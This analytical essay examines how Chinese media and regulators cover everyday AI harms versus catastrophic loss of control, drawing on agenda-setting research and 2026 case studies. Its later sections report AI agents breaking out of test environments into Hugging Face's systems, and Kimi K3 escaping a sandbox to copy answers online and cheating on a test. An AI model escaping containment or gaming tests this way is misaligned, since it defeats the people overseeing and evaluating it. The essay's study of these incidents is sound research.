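In *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, Hilgartner and Bosk (1988) argued that the media and other arenas of public debate have a limited "carrying capacity" for attention, so problems compete for a place and need sustained drama to keep it. Links between the arenas help successful problems grow. AI fraud in China fits this well, since a police notice can become a newspaper article and later an example at a ministry's press conference. They also thought that people deal first with whatever affects them directly, and may have little "surplus compassion" left for other problems.

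Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, put a similar idea into a mathematical model. Zhu called agenda-setting a zero-sum game, meaning that an issue can only join the public agenda at the expense of others. An American evening newscast had about 22 minutes for 12 to 15 stories. Even when pollsters let people name as many important issues as they liked, they named no more than four or five on average. With a single rival issue, the model is:

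ΔP = b(M × Q) − c(N × P)

P is the share of the public most concerned about an issue, and ΔP is the change in that share. Q is the share most concerned about the rival issue, M is the coverage of the issue itself, and N is the coverage of the rival, all measured in the previous period. M × Q represents people who switch from the rival issue because of coverage, and N × P represents people who switch to it. b and c measure the strength of these effects.

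Suppose everyone who worries about AI worries mainly about either everyday harm or catastrophe, and the two kinds of coverage are equally persuasive (b = c). In the model, catastrophe's share of the worriers then settles at its share of the coverage. With 60 stories about catastrophe and 2,940 about everyday harm, that share is 2%. If the police then sent out fewer notices and harm stories fell by half, it would rise to almost 4% with no additional stories about catastrophe, which would be crowding out in the strict sense.

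Zhu tested the model on American news from June 1990 to April 1991, using 16 polls on the country's most important problem. The budget deficit and the Gulf conflict competed for public concern. Around the government shutdown of October 1990, deficit news drew concern away from the conflict. War news drew concern away from the deficit after Iraq invaded Kuwait and again as American troops gathered. But news about either issue increased concern about a third, the recession, probably because reporters often speculated about their effects on the economy.

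Fraud and loss of control are both dangers of AI, so they may be more like the deficit and the recession than the deficit and the war. Zhu also mentions a study of news about AIDS, cancer and sexually transmitted diseases, in which the topics either reinforced each other or had no effect on each other. Thirty years later, *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence* (Peng and Zhu, 2022) still describes whether public issues mainly compete or cooperate as an open question.

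Psychologists have a related hypothesis, the "finite pool of worry", that people worry less about one danger as they worry more about others. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, used the pandemic to test it, surveying the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. The share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% to 0.064% once the pandemic began. Yet people took climate change as seriously as before on three of the four measures, and the fourth hardly changed. Evidently, people can talk less about a danger while still worrying about it.

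*Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* (Liu, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reported a different result from a test in China. Residents of Nanjing considered air pollution less of a risk in 2022 than in 2018–19. Weibo posts from the city about air pollution gradually declined in 2020 and 2021, when there were roughly 300 to 600 posts a quarter about COVID-19. Nanjing's air was also cleaner by then, and residents had more trust in the government's ability to control pollution, but neither change seemed to explain the drop in concern. However, the two surveys reached different people, the first in person and the second online, and Liu and colleagues do not claim that the pandemic definitely caused the drop.

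Even if a pandemic did use up most people's capacity for worry, a series of police bulletins about face-swapping is a much smaller shock, and it would be surprising if it had the same effect.

### What extinction headlines do to readers

Western critics often complain that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in 2024: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

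Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI threatening humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings compared with the control group.

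| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

(An asterisk marks results that remain statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.)

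People who read about extinction became somewhat more worried about it, and in February they also became more worried about immediate harm. The only sign that reading about extinction distracted them from immediate harm was the −0.42 result in May, which narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051) and didn't reappear in the larger June study. Participants in June also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

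This is good evidence against a simple version of the distraction claim, but it tests whether stories about catastrophe reduce concern about immediate harms, and the question for China is whether stories about fraud and jobs reduce concern about catastrophe. A reader made the same point in a comment on *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong forum post that welcomed the findings. The two effects may well differ, because someone who reads about extinction still knows that scams exist, while someone who reads only about scams may never learn that scientists worry about losing control of AI. Hoes and Gilardi have published their data, which include a group that read only about immediate harms, so it is possible to check how those headlines affected concern about extinction. But that wouldn't show how Chinese readers react to a police notice or a warning in Xinhua.

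Hoes and Gilardi's method also makes crowding out harder to find. Their participants could rate every danger highly, whereas respondents in the polls Zhu used had to name the most important problem, so a gain for one issue tended to mean a loss for another. Ratings measure worry better, but Hoes and Gilardi didn't study editors, and an editor with room for one more story faces a choice more like the one in those polls.

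The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, quoted in the LessWrong post, distinguishes between distracting individual readers and distracting groups that try to influence policy. He once believed the distraction argument but no longer thinks either kind has happened in the United States, where campaigners on AI ethics and on AI safety have benefited from each other's work. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, describes the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question. In China, where independent campaign groups hardly exist, the second kind of distraction would mostly happen inside government. CAC officials might spend so much time on unlabelled videos that they neglect dangerous models.

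### What elite students worry about

The Jamestown Foundation's survey of students at Tsinghua and Peking universities gives some idea of how much concern about AI catastrophe persists in China. The researchers recruited students through "Treehole" forums, which only current students can use, and asked them to rank possible risks of AI. Existential risk came third, behind surveillance and misinformation, but got the second-highest number of first-place votes. This suggests that many of these students knew about the idea and took it seriously when they saw it on a list.

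But only 17% of the students agreed that AI might threaten the existence of the human race, while 64% disagreed. When asked for the most likely causes of human extinction, they put AI with harmful goals last, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. Americans had also put AI last when pollsters asked them a nearly identical question, so Chinese news is unlikely to explain the ranking.

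More students (27%) put surveillance first than any other worry. Chinese media rarely criticise the state's use of surveillance, and even joking about it can be risky. Wang describes how police questioned a man soon after he dressed as a surveillance camera for a Halloween parade in Shanghai in 2023. Some students may have been thinking of surveillance by companies rather than the state, but their priorities don't seem to be copied from the news. They also named a politically awkward worry even though they had to give a WeChat ID to get paid, which is a small reason to trust their other answers.

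The survey can't show whether fraud and job loss draw attention away from catastrophic risk, because neither was among the risks in the published ranking. The students are also some of the best-informed young people in the country, and many presumably read a lot besides newspapers.

### A ferry with two culprits

Evidence about newsrooms has to come from what they publish. A study of the Sewol ferry disaster in South Korea offers a useful comparison because it traces how blame can shift from one culprit to another. The ferry sank in April 2014, killing more than 300 people, most of them students on a school trip. Many Koreans blamed President Park Geun-hye's government for the failed rescue. Then the police began a nationwide hunt for the ferry's owner, Yu Byung-eun, and critics suspected that the government was using him as a scapegoat.

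*Redirecting the Focus of the Agenda* (Jang and Park, 2017) tracked 122 days of coverage and found that the government got less attention on days when Yu got more. In online news, when attention to Yu was one standard deviation higher, attention to the government was typically 0.29 standard deviations lower (a standardised coefficient of −0.29). The coefficients were −0.28 and −0.37 in two conservative papers and −0.42 and −0.38 in two liberal ones, although the liberal papers had a strong motive to keep attacking the president. The same pattern appeared on Twitter and in blogs, where space is practically unlimited.

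If a new culprit caused this shift, editors turned their attention away from the government without wishing to protect it. Similarly, once Chinese police name a swindler, reporters may ask less about the company that made the face-swapping software or the bank that accepted the fake face. The comparison is weaker for catastrophic risk, because a fraud story and a warning about extinction aren't rival accounts of the same event.

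The study is correlational, though, and Jang and Park counted mentions rather than blame. Their hypothesis is about the number of articles, but their graph shows shares of the Sewol coverage. If the calculations used shares too, many new articles about Yu's death would have reduced the government's share even if no editor had dropped a story about the government.

### Job loss: an employer or a technology to blame

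Chinese media report job loss even though it is alarming and there is no criminal to arrest. How they cover it seems to depend on whom the worker blames.

Wang mentions a Chinese court's ruling that a company acted illegally when it dismissed a man on the grounds that AI had taken his job. People in China widely discussed the case as an example of balancing innovation with worker protection. It follows the same pattern as the Beijing arbitration award of December 2025.

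Taxi drivers who feared driverless cars got less sympathy. State media compared concerns about their jobs to the Luddite movement, according to The New York Times. The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. Calling someone a Luddite usually implies that their fear is foolish and that progress will go ahead without them.

Both stories are about people losing work to AI, so the kind of harm can't explain the difference. The dismissed man had a complaint against one employer, and the court could settle it without slowing the spread of AI. The drivers objected to the technology itself, and the obvious remedy would be fewer driverless cars. The political safety and development explanations both fit this contrast. So does the public order explanation, because thousands of angry taxi drivers could block a city's roads.

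Competition for readers explains it less well. A driver who may lose his livelihood to a machine is an excellent newspaper subject, much like the delivery riders in People Magazine, and commercial editors should want to tell the story from his side. But The New York Times gives the comparison only one sentence and doesn't name the outlets, so sympathetic articles may have appeared elsewhere.

In January 2026, state media announced an employment plan. China doesn't allow independent trade unions, so officials are almost the only people who can offer workers a general remedy. If editors wait for such a remedy before writing about a danger, articles about job loss should have become more frequent after the announcement. If they follow readers' interests instead, the number of articles should rise and fall with layoffs and new products, whatever the government plans.

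Coverage of job loss therefore weakens the simplest public-order explanation, that officials suppress frightening subjects. It supports a version in which they allow such subjects when they can offer a remedy. But that version is hard to distinguish from the political-safety explanation, because in the known cases the state provides the remedy and an employer gets the blame. Coverage of a government office that replaced its own clerks with AI and offered them retraining would help separate the two, because the story would include a remedy but put the blame on the government, which is politically unsafe.

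### Car crashes that censors didn't leave alone

Crashes involving autonomous driving are an everyday harm, with identifiable victims and usually a company that people can blame. The New York Times reported that censors had removed posts about these crashes, and it cautiously suggests that officials may be silencing pessimists because they are promoting AI as a source of economic growth.

Crashes make attractive stories for editors and self-media accounts, partly because readers may be thinking of buying the product involved. If demand alone decided what people saw, there would be plenty of posts about crashes. The removal of such posts shows that somebody overrode demand, though it doesn't show that anyone does the same with posts about extinction. Like the punishment of Lao Dongyan, it is also evidence against the idea that everyday harm is always safer to discuss.

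The simple version of the political safety explanation, that companies are safe to blame, doesn't easily explain this case either, because a carmaker is a company. Reporters could attack Meituan for endangering its riders in 2020, when regulators were turning against the big platforms. But the state wants driverless cars on the road, and officials must permit them to operate there, so criticism of the cars can raise questions about those officials. Companies may be safe to blame only for products that the state's own plans don't depend on.

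The deletions may have had other causes. Some posts may have been false, since Chinese police have punished people for inventing self-driving accidents. Nervous platforms could have removed true reports along with the fakes. Carmakers may have complained to the platforms, as technology companies do to newspapers. Or censors may have feared public anger, although King, Pan and Roberts found that in 2011 censors mostly left angry posts alone unless the posts concerned collective action.

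Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by collecting the deleted posts. If the state is protecting its plans, posts that criticise the approval of the cars should disappear more often than posts that blame a careless driver. If platforms are only removing fakes, accurate posts should survive. The only evidence so far is one sentence in a newspaper, which gives no dates, brands or numbers.

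### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the simplest version of each explanation. Defenders could adjust any of them to fit a particular case, but an explanation adjusted to fit every case would predict nothing.

| Case | Political safety | Public order | Development | Routine and market | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Reported | Reported, with police advice | Reported as fixable | Reported | Very common, often supplied by police |
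| Job loss | Reported if an employer is to blame | Played down | Reported as a passing cost | Widely reported | Reported, sometimes with an official remedy; taxi drivers' fears dismissed |
| Driving crashes | Reported, since a company is to blame | Reported if officials can offer a remedy | Reported as fixable | Widely reported | Wide interest online, but censors removed posts |
| Foreign essays on superintelligence | Reported, with passages on China cut | Played down | Played down | Reported to engineers and investors | Reported by technology and finance outlets, some of which cut passages on China; little in central party media |
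| Official texts on loss of control | Reported, since officials wrote them | Left to specialists | Reported as under control | Reported at launches and summits | Public but written for specialists; press coverage uncounted |

None of the explanations, in its simple form, predicts the removal of posts about crashes. The political safety explanation needs the smallest change, because it already assumes that editors and platforms avoid blaming the state, and they may see criticism of a product the state favours as a form of blame. The development explanation needs a larger change, because it has to assume that people who believe in driverless cars also fear that bad news will scare off buyers or investors.

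Chinese outlets covered the foreign essays, which counts against the explanation based on public order and development. The market explains which outlets covered them, and political safety explains the cuts. Both can apply to the same essay. An editor may choose it because investors will read it, then remove a paragraph about the party because it could cause trouble.

Coverage after the release of official texts on loss of control could separate the two explanations. If fear keeps editors away from catastrophe, the AI Safety Governance Framework should have reassured them, because nobody gets into trouble for quoting a document issued under CAC guidance. Articles about loss of control should then have become more common after September 2024, and again after version 2.0 appeared a year later. If editors find the subject too abstract, coverage would have returned to its earlier level once they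 had reported the launches. Nobody seems to have counted the articles, although comparing the three months before and after each launch would be fairly easy.

### Studies that would decide

New data on deletions would be the most direct evidence of censorship. Researchers could repeat the study by King, Pan and Roberts with posts about AI, comparing posts about a Chinese laboratory losing control of a model with posts about an American one, and posts about crashes involving Chinese cars with posts about crashes involving foreign cars. If political safety is the explanation, censors should delete more posts when the company is Chinese, but if they generally want to avoid alarming people, the company's nationality should make little difference.

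Such a study would not have to be very large. About 440 posts in each group would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting the difference if censors deleted 13% of one group, which was the overall rate in 2011, and 20% of the other. In practice they would need more, because many posts discuss the same event and censors may remove them together. The study would still not detect self-censorship.

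Comparing outlets that have different owners but similar readers could help show whether state ownership or audience matters more. Duff found little about the essays in central party media, but these outlets differ from technology sites in both their owners and their readers. State-owned Yicai and the finance pages of Sina, a private company, both serve people interested in business. If Yicai carries as many warnings about loss of control as Sina does, state ownership probably matters less than the audience. Researchers would have to count Sina's own articles separately from those it republishes.

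A Chinese version of Hoes and Gilardi's experiments could test whether reading about AI's present harms makes people less concerned about catastrophic risk. One group would read about fraud, rumours and lost jobs, another about loss of control over AI, a third about both, and a control group about something unrelated to AI. Participants would rate each danger separately and also choose the most important one. Comparing the two answers would show whether their concern about a danger had fallen or they had only ranked another danger higher. Researchers could also let participants pick an article to read next. If people who had read about fraud chose the article on loss of control less often than the control group did, that would be the first direct evidence from China that reading about one AI danger displaces interest in another.

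Researchers can't randomly assign stories to editors, so newsrooms need a different test, which could compare coverage before and after police announcements. The Ministry of Public Security's press conference on 24 July 2026, for example, filled news sites with stories about AI crime, and its date was unrelated to how many catastrophe stories were waiting to run. If catastrophe stories regularly became rarer on such days and didn't appear later in the week, coverage of everyday harm would be displacing them. But catastrophe stories are so rare that researchers would need many outlets and several years of announcements to detect the drop.

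## Whether concern about everyday harm could lead to concern about catastrophe

Stories about fraud and rumours might also make people readier to worry about catastrophe, rather than crowding that worry out. A grandmother who hears from the police that AI can imitate her grandson's voice has learned that AI can be dangerous, so a warning about an AI that nobody controls may sound less like science fiction to her. But she may also conclude that AI is dangerous only when swindlers use it, in which case more such stories would bring her no closer to sharing Zeng Yi's worry about extinction.

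### From a cloned voice to loss of control

Concern about everyday harm might lead to concern about catastrophe by making AI risk familiar. Few people think about the dangers of a technology before it has hurt somebody like them, and fraud stories make AI risk a subject of ordinary conversation. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments give slight support to the idea that worry about one AI danger can spread to another, but in those experiments it spread from catastrophe to everyday harm rather than the reverse.

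Everyday harm also gives the state a reason to build agencies and write rules. Fake content, and above all politically sensitive content, led the CAC to make companies register their AI services. By the end of August 2026, companies had filed 1,112 generative AI services with the authorities and registered 731 applications or functions, according to CCTV News. Officials who already have such a list and the power to demand tests can add a test for dangerous behaviour far more easily than they could set up a new regulator. The national computer emergency response centre already deals with both everyday and catastrophic risks. It helped to publish the AI Safety Governance Framework, which includes a scenario of an AI that seeks power, and in 2026 it warned the public about a popular AI agent.

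However, an agency can keep looking for the problems it was set up to find. For example, inspectors who have spent years checking chatbots for forbidden political answers may still be checking for those when the models become dangerous in other ways.

The last part of the argument is about the word 失控 (shikong, "loss of control"). Chinese speakers use it for a skidding car or an angry crowd, so journalists can apply it to a small AI accident without explaining it. Readers who have seen it in such reports will then recognise it when an official or a scientist uses it about something much worse. But if readers come to think of 失控 as a program that malfunctioned and had to be restarted, a warning that humanity might lose control of AI could sound like a warning about a software fault.

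### What an arrest teaches

Most fraud stories have a human culprit, so they do little to prepare readers for a danger that may have none. In October 2026 a Hangzhou court published the case of two offenders who had used AI-generated videos of other people's faces to break into accounts on a shopping platform. Science and Technology Daily asked Wei Jiaqi, an expert at a Chinese security company, who should bear the risk. He first named the criminals, who he said should be punished by law, and then the platforms, the regulators and the public. He said people shouldn't reject a new technology because somebody might misuse it, and companies shouldn't simply pass the risk on to ordinary users.

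This is sensible advice about fraud, and readers who follow it will want better security and a faster police response, but it gives them no reason to ask whether anyone can control the technology.

A face-swap fraud succeeds because the AI does what the swindler asks, whereas an AI that escapes control does something nobody asked for. Someone who has read about fifty such frauds has seen AI follow instructions each time, and so has no reason yet to wonder whether it always will.

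More fraud stories could therefore make the other danger harder to notice. Suppose a reader sees 100 stories about AI harm in a year, and five of them have no human culprit. If the police then double their output and the other 95 stories become 190, those five fall from 5% to 2.6% of the total. The reader still sees all five, but an arrest now looks even more like the usual outcome.

Chinese readers do know of harms that no criminal caused. People Magazine's investigation of delivery riders blamed a system of algorithms, and stories about lost jobs seldom identify a wrongdoer. These stories prepare readers better than fraud stories do for the idea that a system can hurt people while everyone follows the rules. But in both cases the AI is doing what a company wants, so the obvious remedy is to change what the company wants, by law if necessary.

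AI fraud may do more to prepare specialists for catastrophic risk than it does to prepare newspaper readers. Wei also argued that safety tests should cover the newest models and forgery methods nobody has seen before, not only known attacks. Engineers who get used to testing this way could do the same with more dangerous systems, even if the public never hears about it.

### The lobster craze

AI agents are the most likely way for concern about everyday harm to lead to concern about catastrophe, because an agent can do damage by itself while its owner is asleep. Many people in China got their first agent in early 2026, when crowds queued to have the open-source agent OpenClaw installed. They nicknamed it "lobster" and spoke of raising one. *‘Raise a lobster’* (Gordon, 2026) described OpenClaw as the latest craze to transform China's AI sector.

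Companies and local governments encouraged the craze. Tencent launched a desktop version called Work Buddy and a one-click version for phones, while Alibaba, Baidu and JD.com released their own products, according to Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026). Cities including Shenzhen and Wuxi announced subsidies of 2 million to 10 million yuan to attract start-ups.

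Official warnings followed within days. On 8 March Xinhua's WeChat account introduced OpenClaw to its readers and warned of its risks, according to Global Times' *China's state news media issues security warning over OpenClaw* (2026). The emergency response centre issued an alert on 10 March. The next day a software vulnerability database under the industry ministry published "six dos and six don'ts", which Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026) summarised. *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026) reports that the police ministry's information security centre issued another warning on 13 March, and that joint guidelines for users, companies, cloud providers and developers followed on 22 March.

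These warnings mostly treated OpenClaw as badly protected software. *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw* (Liao and Chen, 2026) explains that the response centre was worried about weak default settings, which could let an attacker take over the whole computer, and about people installing or using the agent improperly. In this account, the user loses control to a human hacker rather than to the agent. As in fraud coverage, the authorities respond by telling people how to be careful.

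China Daily's *Security calls for safe-clipping 'lobster' claws* (2026), a comment in the state press, went a little further and warned against giving agents too much access to data. But the warning came after praise for the government's plans to build a "smart economy", and the title recommended making the "lobster" agents safe rather than giving them up.

Unexpected bills were a purer case of harm by the tool itself, since nobody had tricked the users or stolen from them. According to the OECD's *AI Agent 'OpenClaw' Causes Academic Fraud and Financial Loss* (2026), China News reported in March that some users had to pay far more than they expected because the agent kept running. This is a tiny loss of control, but it resembles the catastrophic kind in that the agent carried on when its owner would have wanted it to stop. China News presented it as a consumer story, with an expert explaining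 the hidden costs of an "electronic lobster".

### Rules for agents

Officials used much stronger language in May 2026, when the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a joint policy on AI agents that named "operational loss of control" as a security risk, CNA reported. Under the policy, developers must get better at detecting improper behaviour by an agent, intervening, blocking it and recovering from it. Users should know what an agent decides by itself and keep the final decision. Officials have also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents, which Brian Tse of Concordia AI expects to be the first in the world.

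This policy is the best evidence that concern about everyday harm is starting to lead to concern about catastrophe inside the government. It treats loss of control, like data poisoning and software vulnerabilities, as a practical problem that a company has to manage. It mostly covers agents people already use, whereas the Framework describes an AI that doesn't exist yet.

The policy came about two months after the lobster craze. The craze probably made loss of control a more urgent subject, but officials were already aware of it, since the Framework had named it in 2024. The three government bodies may well have started work on their joint policy before the craze began.

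"Operational" loss of control is also a narrow phrase. It covers an agent that deletes the wrong files or ignores an instruction to stop, where a company can reasonably promise to repair the damage, but nobody can promise that after an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The NDTV version of the same Reuters report adds that Chinese standards allow developers to commission outside safety assessments and expect outside researchers to test open models. If someone requested it, such tests could also check for the more serious danger.

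### How Chinese media explained the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. Two days after OpenAI admitted this, Hong Kong's 星岛头条 published *AI失控︱OpenAI旗下AI代理自行入侵初创公司 专家：网络安全响警钟* (2026), whose headline begins with "AI out of control" (失控). Mainland outlets used the word just as freely. People's Daily wrote on 6 August that OpenAI's models had gone out of control, and Xinhua's website carried the commentary.

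The mainland outlets disagreed about the cause, though.

| Outlet and date | What its report or its experts blamed |
|---|---|
| China Newsweek, 26 July | OpenAI's decision to relax the models' safety limits, in the view of some people in the industry |
| People's Daily, 6 August | Governance that hadn't kept up with the technology |
| Science and Technology Daily, 29 August | Agents that looked for shortcuts, and early warning signs on which OpenAI failed to act |
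| The Paper, 29 September | Models that cheated to reach a goal, though faulty test settings caused some of the incidents |
| CCTV News, 11 October | The nature of the technology, an industry moving faster than its safety work, and users who misjudge what AI can do |

America as a country isn't to blame in any of these explanations. The attacks on Amodei in September were far more geopolitical, perhaps because he had proposed restrictions on China, whereas the Hugging Face intrusion was an accident that reporters could explain.

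Several of the reports also said that no human had ordered the attack. In The Paper, Li Zhongrui, a security researcher, contrasted this with older threats, which usually had a malicious person behind them. Hu Yanping, a professor in Shanghai, said that agents occasionally do things that have nothing to do with their task, and that such cases are the rarest and the most dangerous. These remarks describe a different danger from the one in fraud stories, where a person uses AI to deceive others.

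Liu Zhiyuan, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, told China Newsweek that the OpenAI case had led people to overestimate the risk of losing control of AI. He said AI was still a tool, and he saw a contest between people with powerful technology rather than a conflict between people and AI. Yet he called such incidents inevitable now that agents carry out real tasks, and he wanted more detailed laws on what agents may do. The magazine also included an opposing view from Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who said that society doesn't yet know how to build such agents safely.

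An explainer video from Science and Technology Daily promised to answer whether AI might one day become conscious and "rebel", and what people should watch out for in daily use. Newspapers ask the second question after phone scams. Readers can use the answer, whereas they can do little about an AI agent in an American laboratory.

The People's Daily commentary presented the story as a national success. Several American models had refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack because of their safety limits, so its engineers used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model. The commentary's writer, Meng Fanzhe, took this as evidence that open models can make AI safer. He compared AI to a very fast horse that needs direction and rules, and repeated the leadership's position that AI must stay under human control. The paper therefore accepted that AI had escaped control and concluded that China's approach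 was right.

Central party media are evidently allowed to discuss loss of control, at least when a real accident has happened and the company is American.

The mainland reports by China Newsweek, People's Daily, Science and Technology Daily and CCTV News also describe dangers far smaller than mass death. In Singapore, Zaobao mentioned the Hugging Face intrusion in a report on Paul Christiano, an American AI official and new board member of OpenAI's foundation. Christiano had written that most people might die if superintelligent AI got out of control. Mainland readers could find similar warnings elsewhere, as Guancha's headline about Zeng shows, but these four outlets didn't use the intrusion to explain them.

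CCTV News came closest to connecting everyday harm with catastrophe. After listing foreign incidents, it added in one sentence that face-swap fraud and AI-generated rumours in China "likewise" threatened people's property and order online. A viewer could conclude that fraud and runaway agents are part of the same problem. But the sentence also divides the dangers by country, with loss of control abroad and fraud in China.

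The rest of the report was about how China was building a "safety belt" for AI, but in it Cheng Ying, a researcher at a state-backed institute, said that registration and isolated test environments no longer suit agents with so much autonomy. She wanted agents to have identities, limited permissions and activity logs. She also explained how one agent's failure could spread through connected systems until it became a systemic risk. Reasoning like this could lead a viewer from concern about a small accident to concern about a large one.

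### A Chinese model in a British test environment

In August 2026 the American company Frontier Security said that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had escaped from a test environment built with British government software and looked up the answers online, without attacking anyone. This was a much better test of what Chinese media will say, because editors couldn't blame an American laboratory for the model.

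Chinese media covered the Kimi K3 episode within days. *Kimi K3也失控了…学霸AI逃离沙箱只为找答案* (2026), from the technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), said in its headline that the model had "also" lost control, and described it as a star pupil who had escaped only to find the answers. The article called the episode a small "loss of control", in quotation marks, and added a cheerful emoticon. But it also reported Frontier's serious complaint that Kimi K3 lacked the safeguards of other advanced models.

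National Business Daily was more thorough and more defensive. 每日经济新闻's *Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”！是失控还是测试有漏洞？* (2026) asked in its headline whether the model had lost control or the test was faulty, and the original headline added that Chinese models were far less capable of cyberattacks than American ones. To support this, the article cited a joint British and American assessment in which Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on one test of attacking software flaws, while a leading American model scored 76.2%. Despite the reassuring headline, the article also reported the assessors' more worrying conclusion that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself in a simulation.

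The outlets had good reasons for their mild coverage. Britain's AI Security Institute called Frontier's account "inaccurate and irresponsible" and said the company had set up the test incorrectly, while Frontier insisted it had used the default settings. Kimi K3 also hadn't broken into anyone's systems, unlike OpenAI's agents. Foreign coverage was still harsher. In Bloomberg's *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*, Frontier's chief executive said the lack of safeguards made Kimi K3 "a very good hacking model".

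This coverage is evidence against the strongest version of the political safety explanation, that Chinese media can't say a Chinese laboratory's model got out of control. Two outlets said that one had or asked whether it had, and both articles also appeared on Phoenix's website. A weaker version, that editors prefer examples from abroad, could still be true. When CCTV News listed the year's incidents two months later, it included British tests of AI assistants and a suspected attack on South Korean banks, but not Kimi K3. Its editors may have preferred foreign examples, or they may have left Kimi K3 out because the facts were in dispute or because nobody was hurt.

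每日经济新闻 also reported that American members of Congress had demanded explanations from OpenAI and Anthropic, but it mentioned no Chinese official who had put similar questions to Moonshot, which declined to comment. Moonshot's own technical report in July had warned that more capable agents explore their surroundings more aggressively and may try to cheat, and an expert quoted in the article called for independent auditors. Reporters therefore had material for a critical domestic story, but no official demand had given them a reason to pursue it.

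### Smog, carbon and *Under the Dome*

In China, concern about smog has already helped with a more distant danger, climate change. In January 2013, the smog in Beijing became so bad that foreigners called it the "airpocalypse". People could see it and feel it in their throats, and parents bought masks and air purifiers, while climate change was a much more abstract worry.

The government responded to the smog with policies that also reduced carbon emissions. In September 2013 the State Council told the region around Beijing to cut its fine-particle pollution by a quarter by 2017. It also capped coal's share of the national energy supply and largely stopped new coal-fired power plants in three heavily populated regions. The following year, Xi promised alongside President Obama that China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030. China's coal use fell for several years after 2013,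 partly because heavy industry grew more slowly, but later rose again. In 2018 the government moved climate policy to a new environment ministry that also handled air pollution.

When people demanded clean air, officials who already wanted to use less coal for several reasons gained a popular argument for doing so. This didn't require the public to worry about climate change. If AI follows the same course, anger about fraud or runaway agents could lead to better protection against catastrophe while newspapers still report little about catastrophic risk.

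The documentary *Under the Dome* (穹顶之下) shows how far the state let journalists take part in public debate about smog. Chai Jing, a former reporter for China Central Television, released it online on 28 February 2015. She explained where China's smog came from and criticised weak enforcement and the power of the state-owned oil companies. The People's Daily website helped promote the film, and the new environment minister, Chen Jining, compared it to *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's book about pesticides. It had more than 100 million views within days. Then the propaganda authorities told media to stop promoting it, and Chinese video sites took it down about a week after its release, during the annual session of the national legislature.

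The campaign against pollution continued without the film. Officials evidently agreed with much of what Chai said about the smog, but they did not want an independent journalist to lead a national argument about who was responsible. They might treat a Chinese film on AI similarly, welcoming it while it seemed to support policy and removing it once millions of people began to discuss why state agencies had allowed the danger.

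The comparison fails in one important respect, because fraud and loss of control over AI have no common source. Smog and carbon dioxide come largely from the same coal, so closing a dirty boiler reduces both. If Chinese banks could detect every face swap, swindlers would lose a method, but an advanced AI would be just as hard to control.

Even with coal, reducing smog sometimes conflicted with reducing carbon emissions. Filters on a power station can remove most of the sulphur and soot but not the carbon dioxide. Plants that turn coal into gas can clean a distant city's air while increasing total emissions. Officials who cared only about smog could therefore have cleared it while making climate change worse. Like the filters, labels on AI videos address what people complain about without reducing the larger danger.

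The closest parallel to coal in AI is giving agents excessive permissions. Limiting what an agent can spend, delete or connect to protects users from surprise bills and stolen data, and also makes it harder for a misbehaving agent to cause wider damage. Activity logs and a reliable way to stop an agent help in both ways too. But these measures apply to agents in use, and the most dangerous model might still be in a laboratory, with broad access that its developers granted for research and no consumer complaints about it.

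Smog was also easy to track through public measurements. The American embassy in Beijing published hourly readings of fine particles, which people compared with the milder official descriptions, and in 2012 the city began publishing its own hourly figures. There is no equivalent daily reading for the risk of losing control of AI. Foreign assessments of Chinese models, such as the one on Kimi K3, might put similar pressure on Chinese regulators to publish results, but few people can judge the risk from a score on a hacking test.

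### Signs to look for

The clearest sign would be a report in People's Daily or on China Central Television that calls an accident with a Chinese company's agent 失控 ("loss of control") and goes on to discuss the more serious kind described in the Framework. The accident might involve deleted hospital records or money sent to the wrong accounts. The word alone would be weak evidence, since QbitAI has already used it jokingly about Kimi K3. The report's explanation of the accident would matter more, because a report that blamed the user's settings would resemble the OpenClaw warnings, while one that examined why the developer couldn't predict or stop the agent would have begun to treat the system as the problem.

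Official announcements could show the change sooner. Once the mandatory standard for agents takes effect, regulators will be able to punish a developer whose agent ignores a command to stop, even if no criminal was involved. They could then publish lists of typical cases, as they do for rumours, and these would give newspapers a regular supply of stories about AI that disobeyed its owner. If the lists included only cases of agents used for fraud or pornography, that would suggest regulators were fitting the new technology into their old categories.

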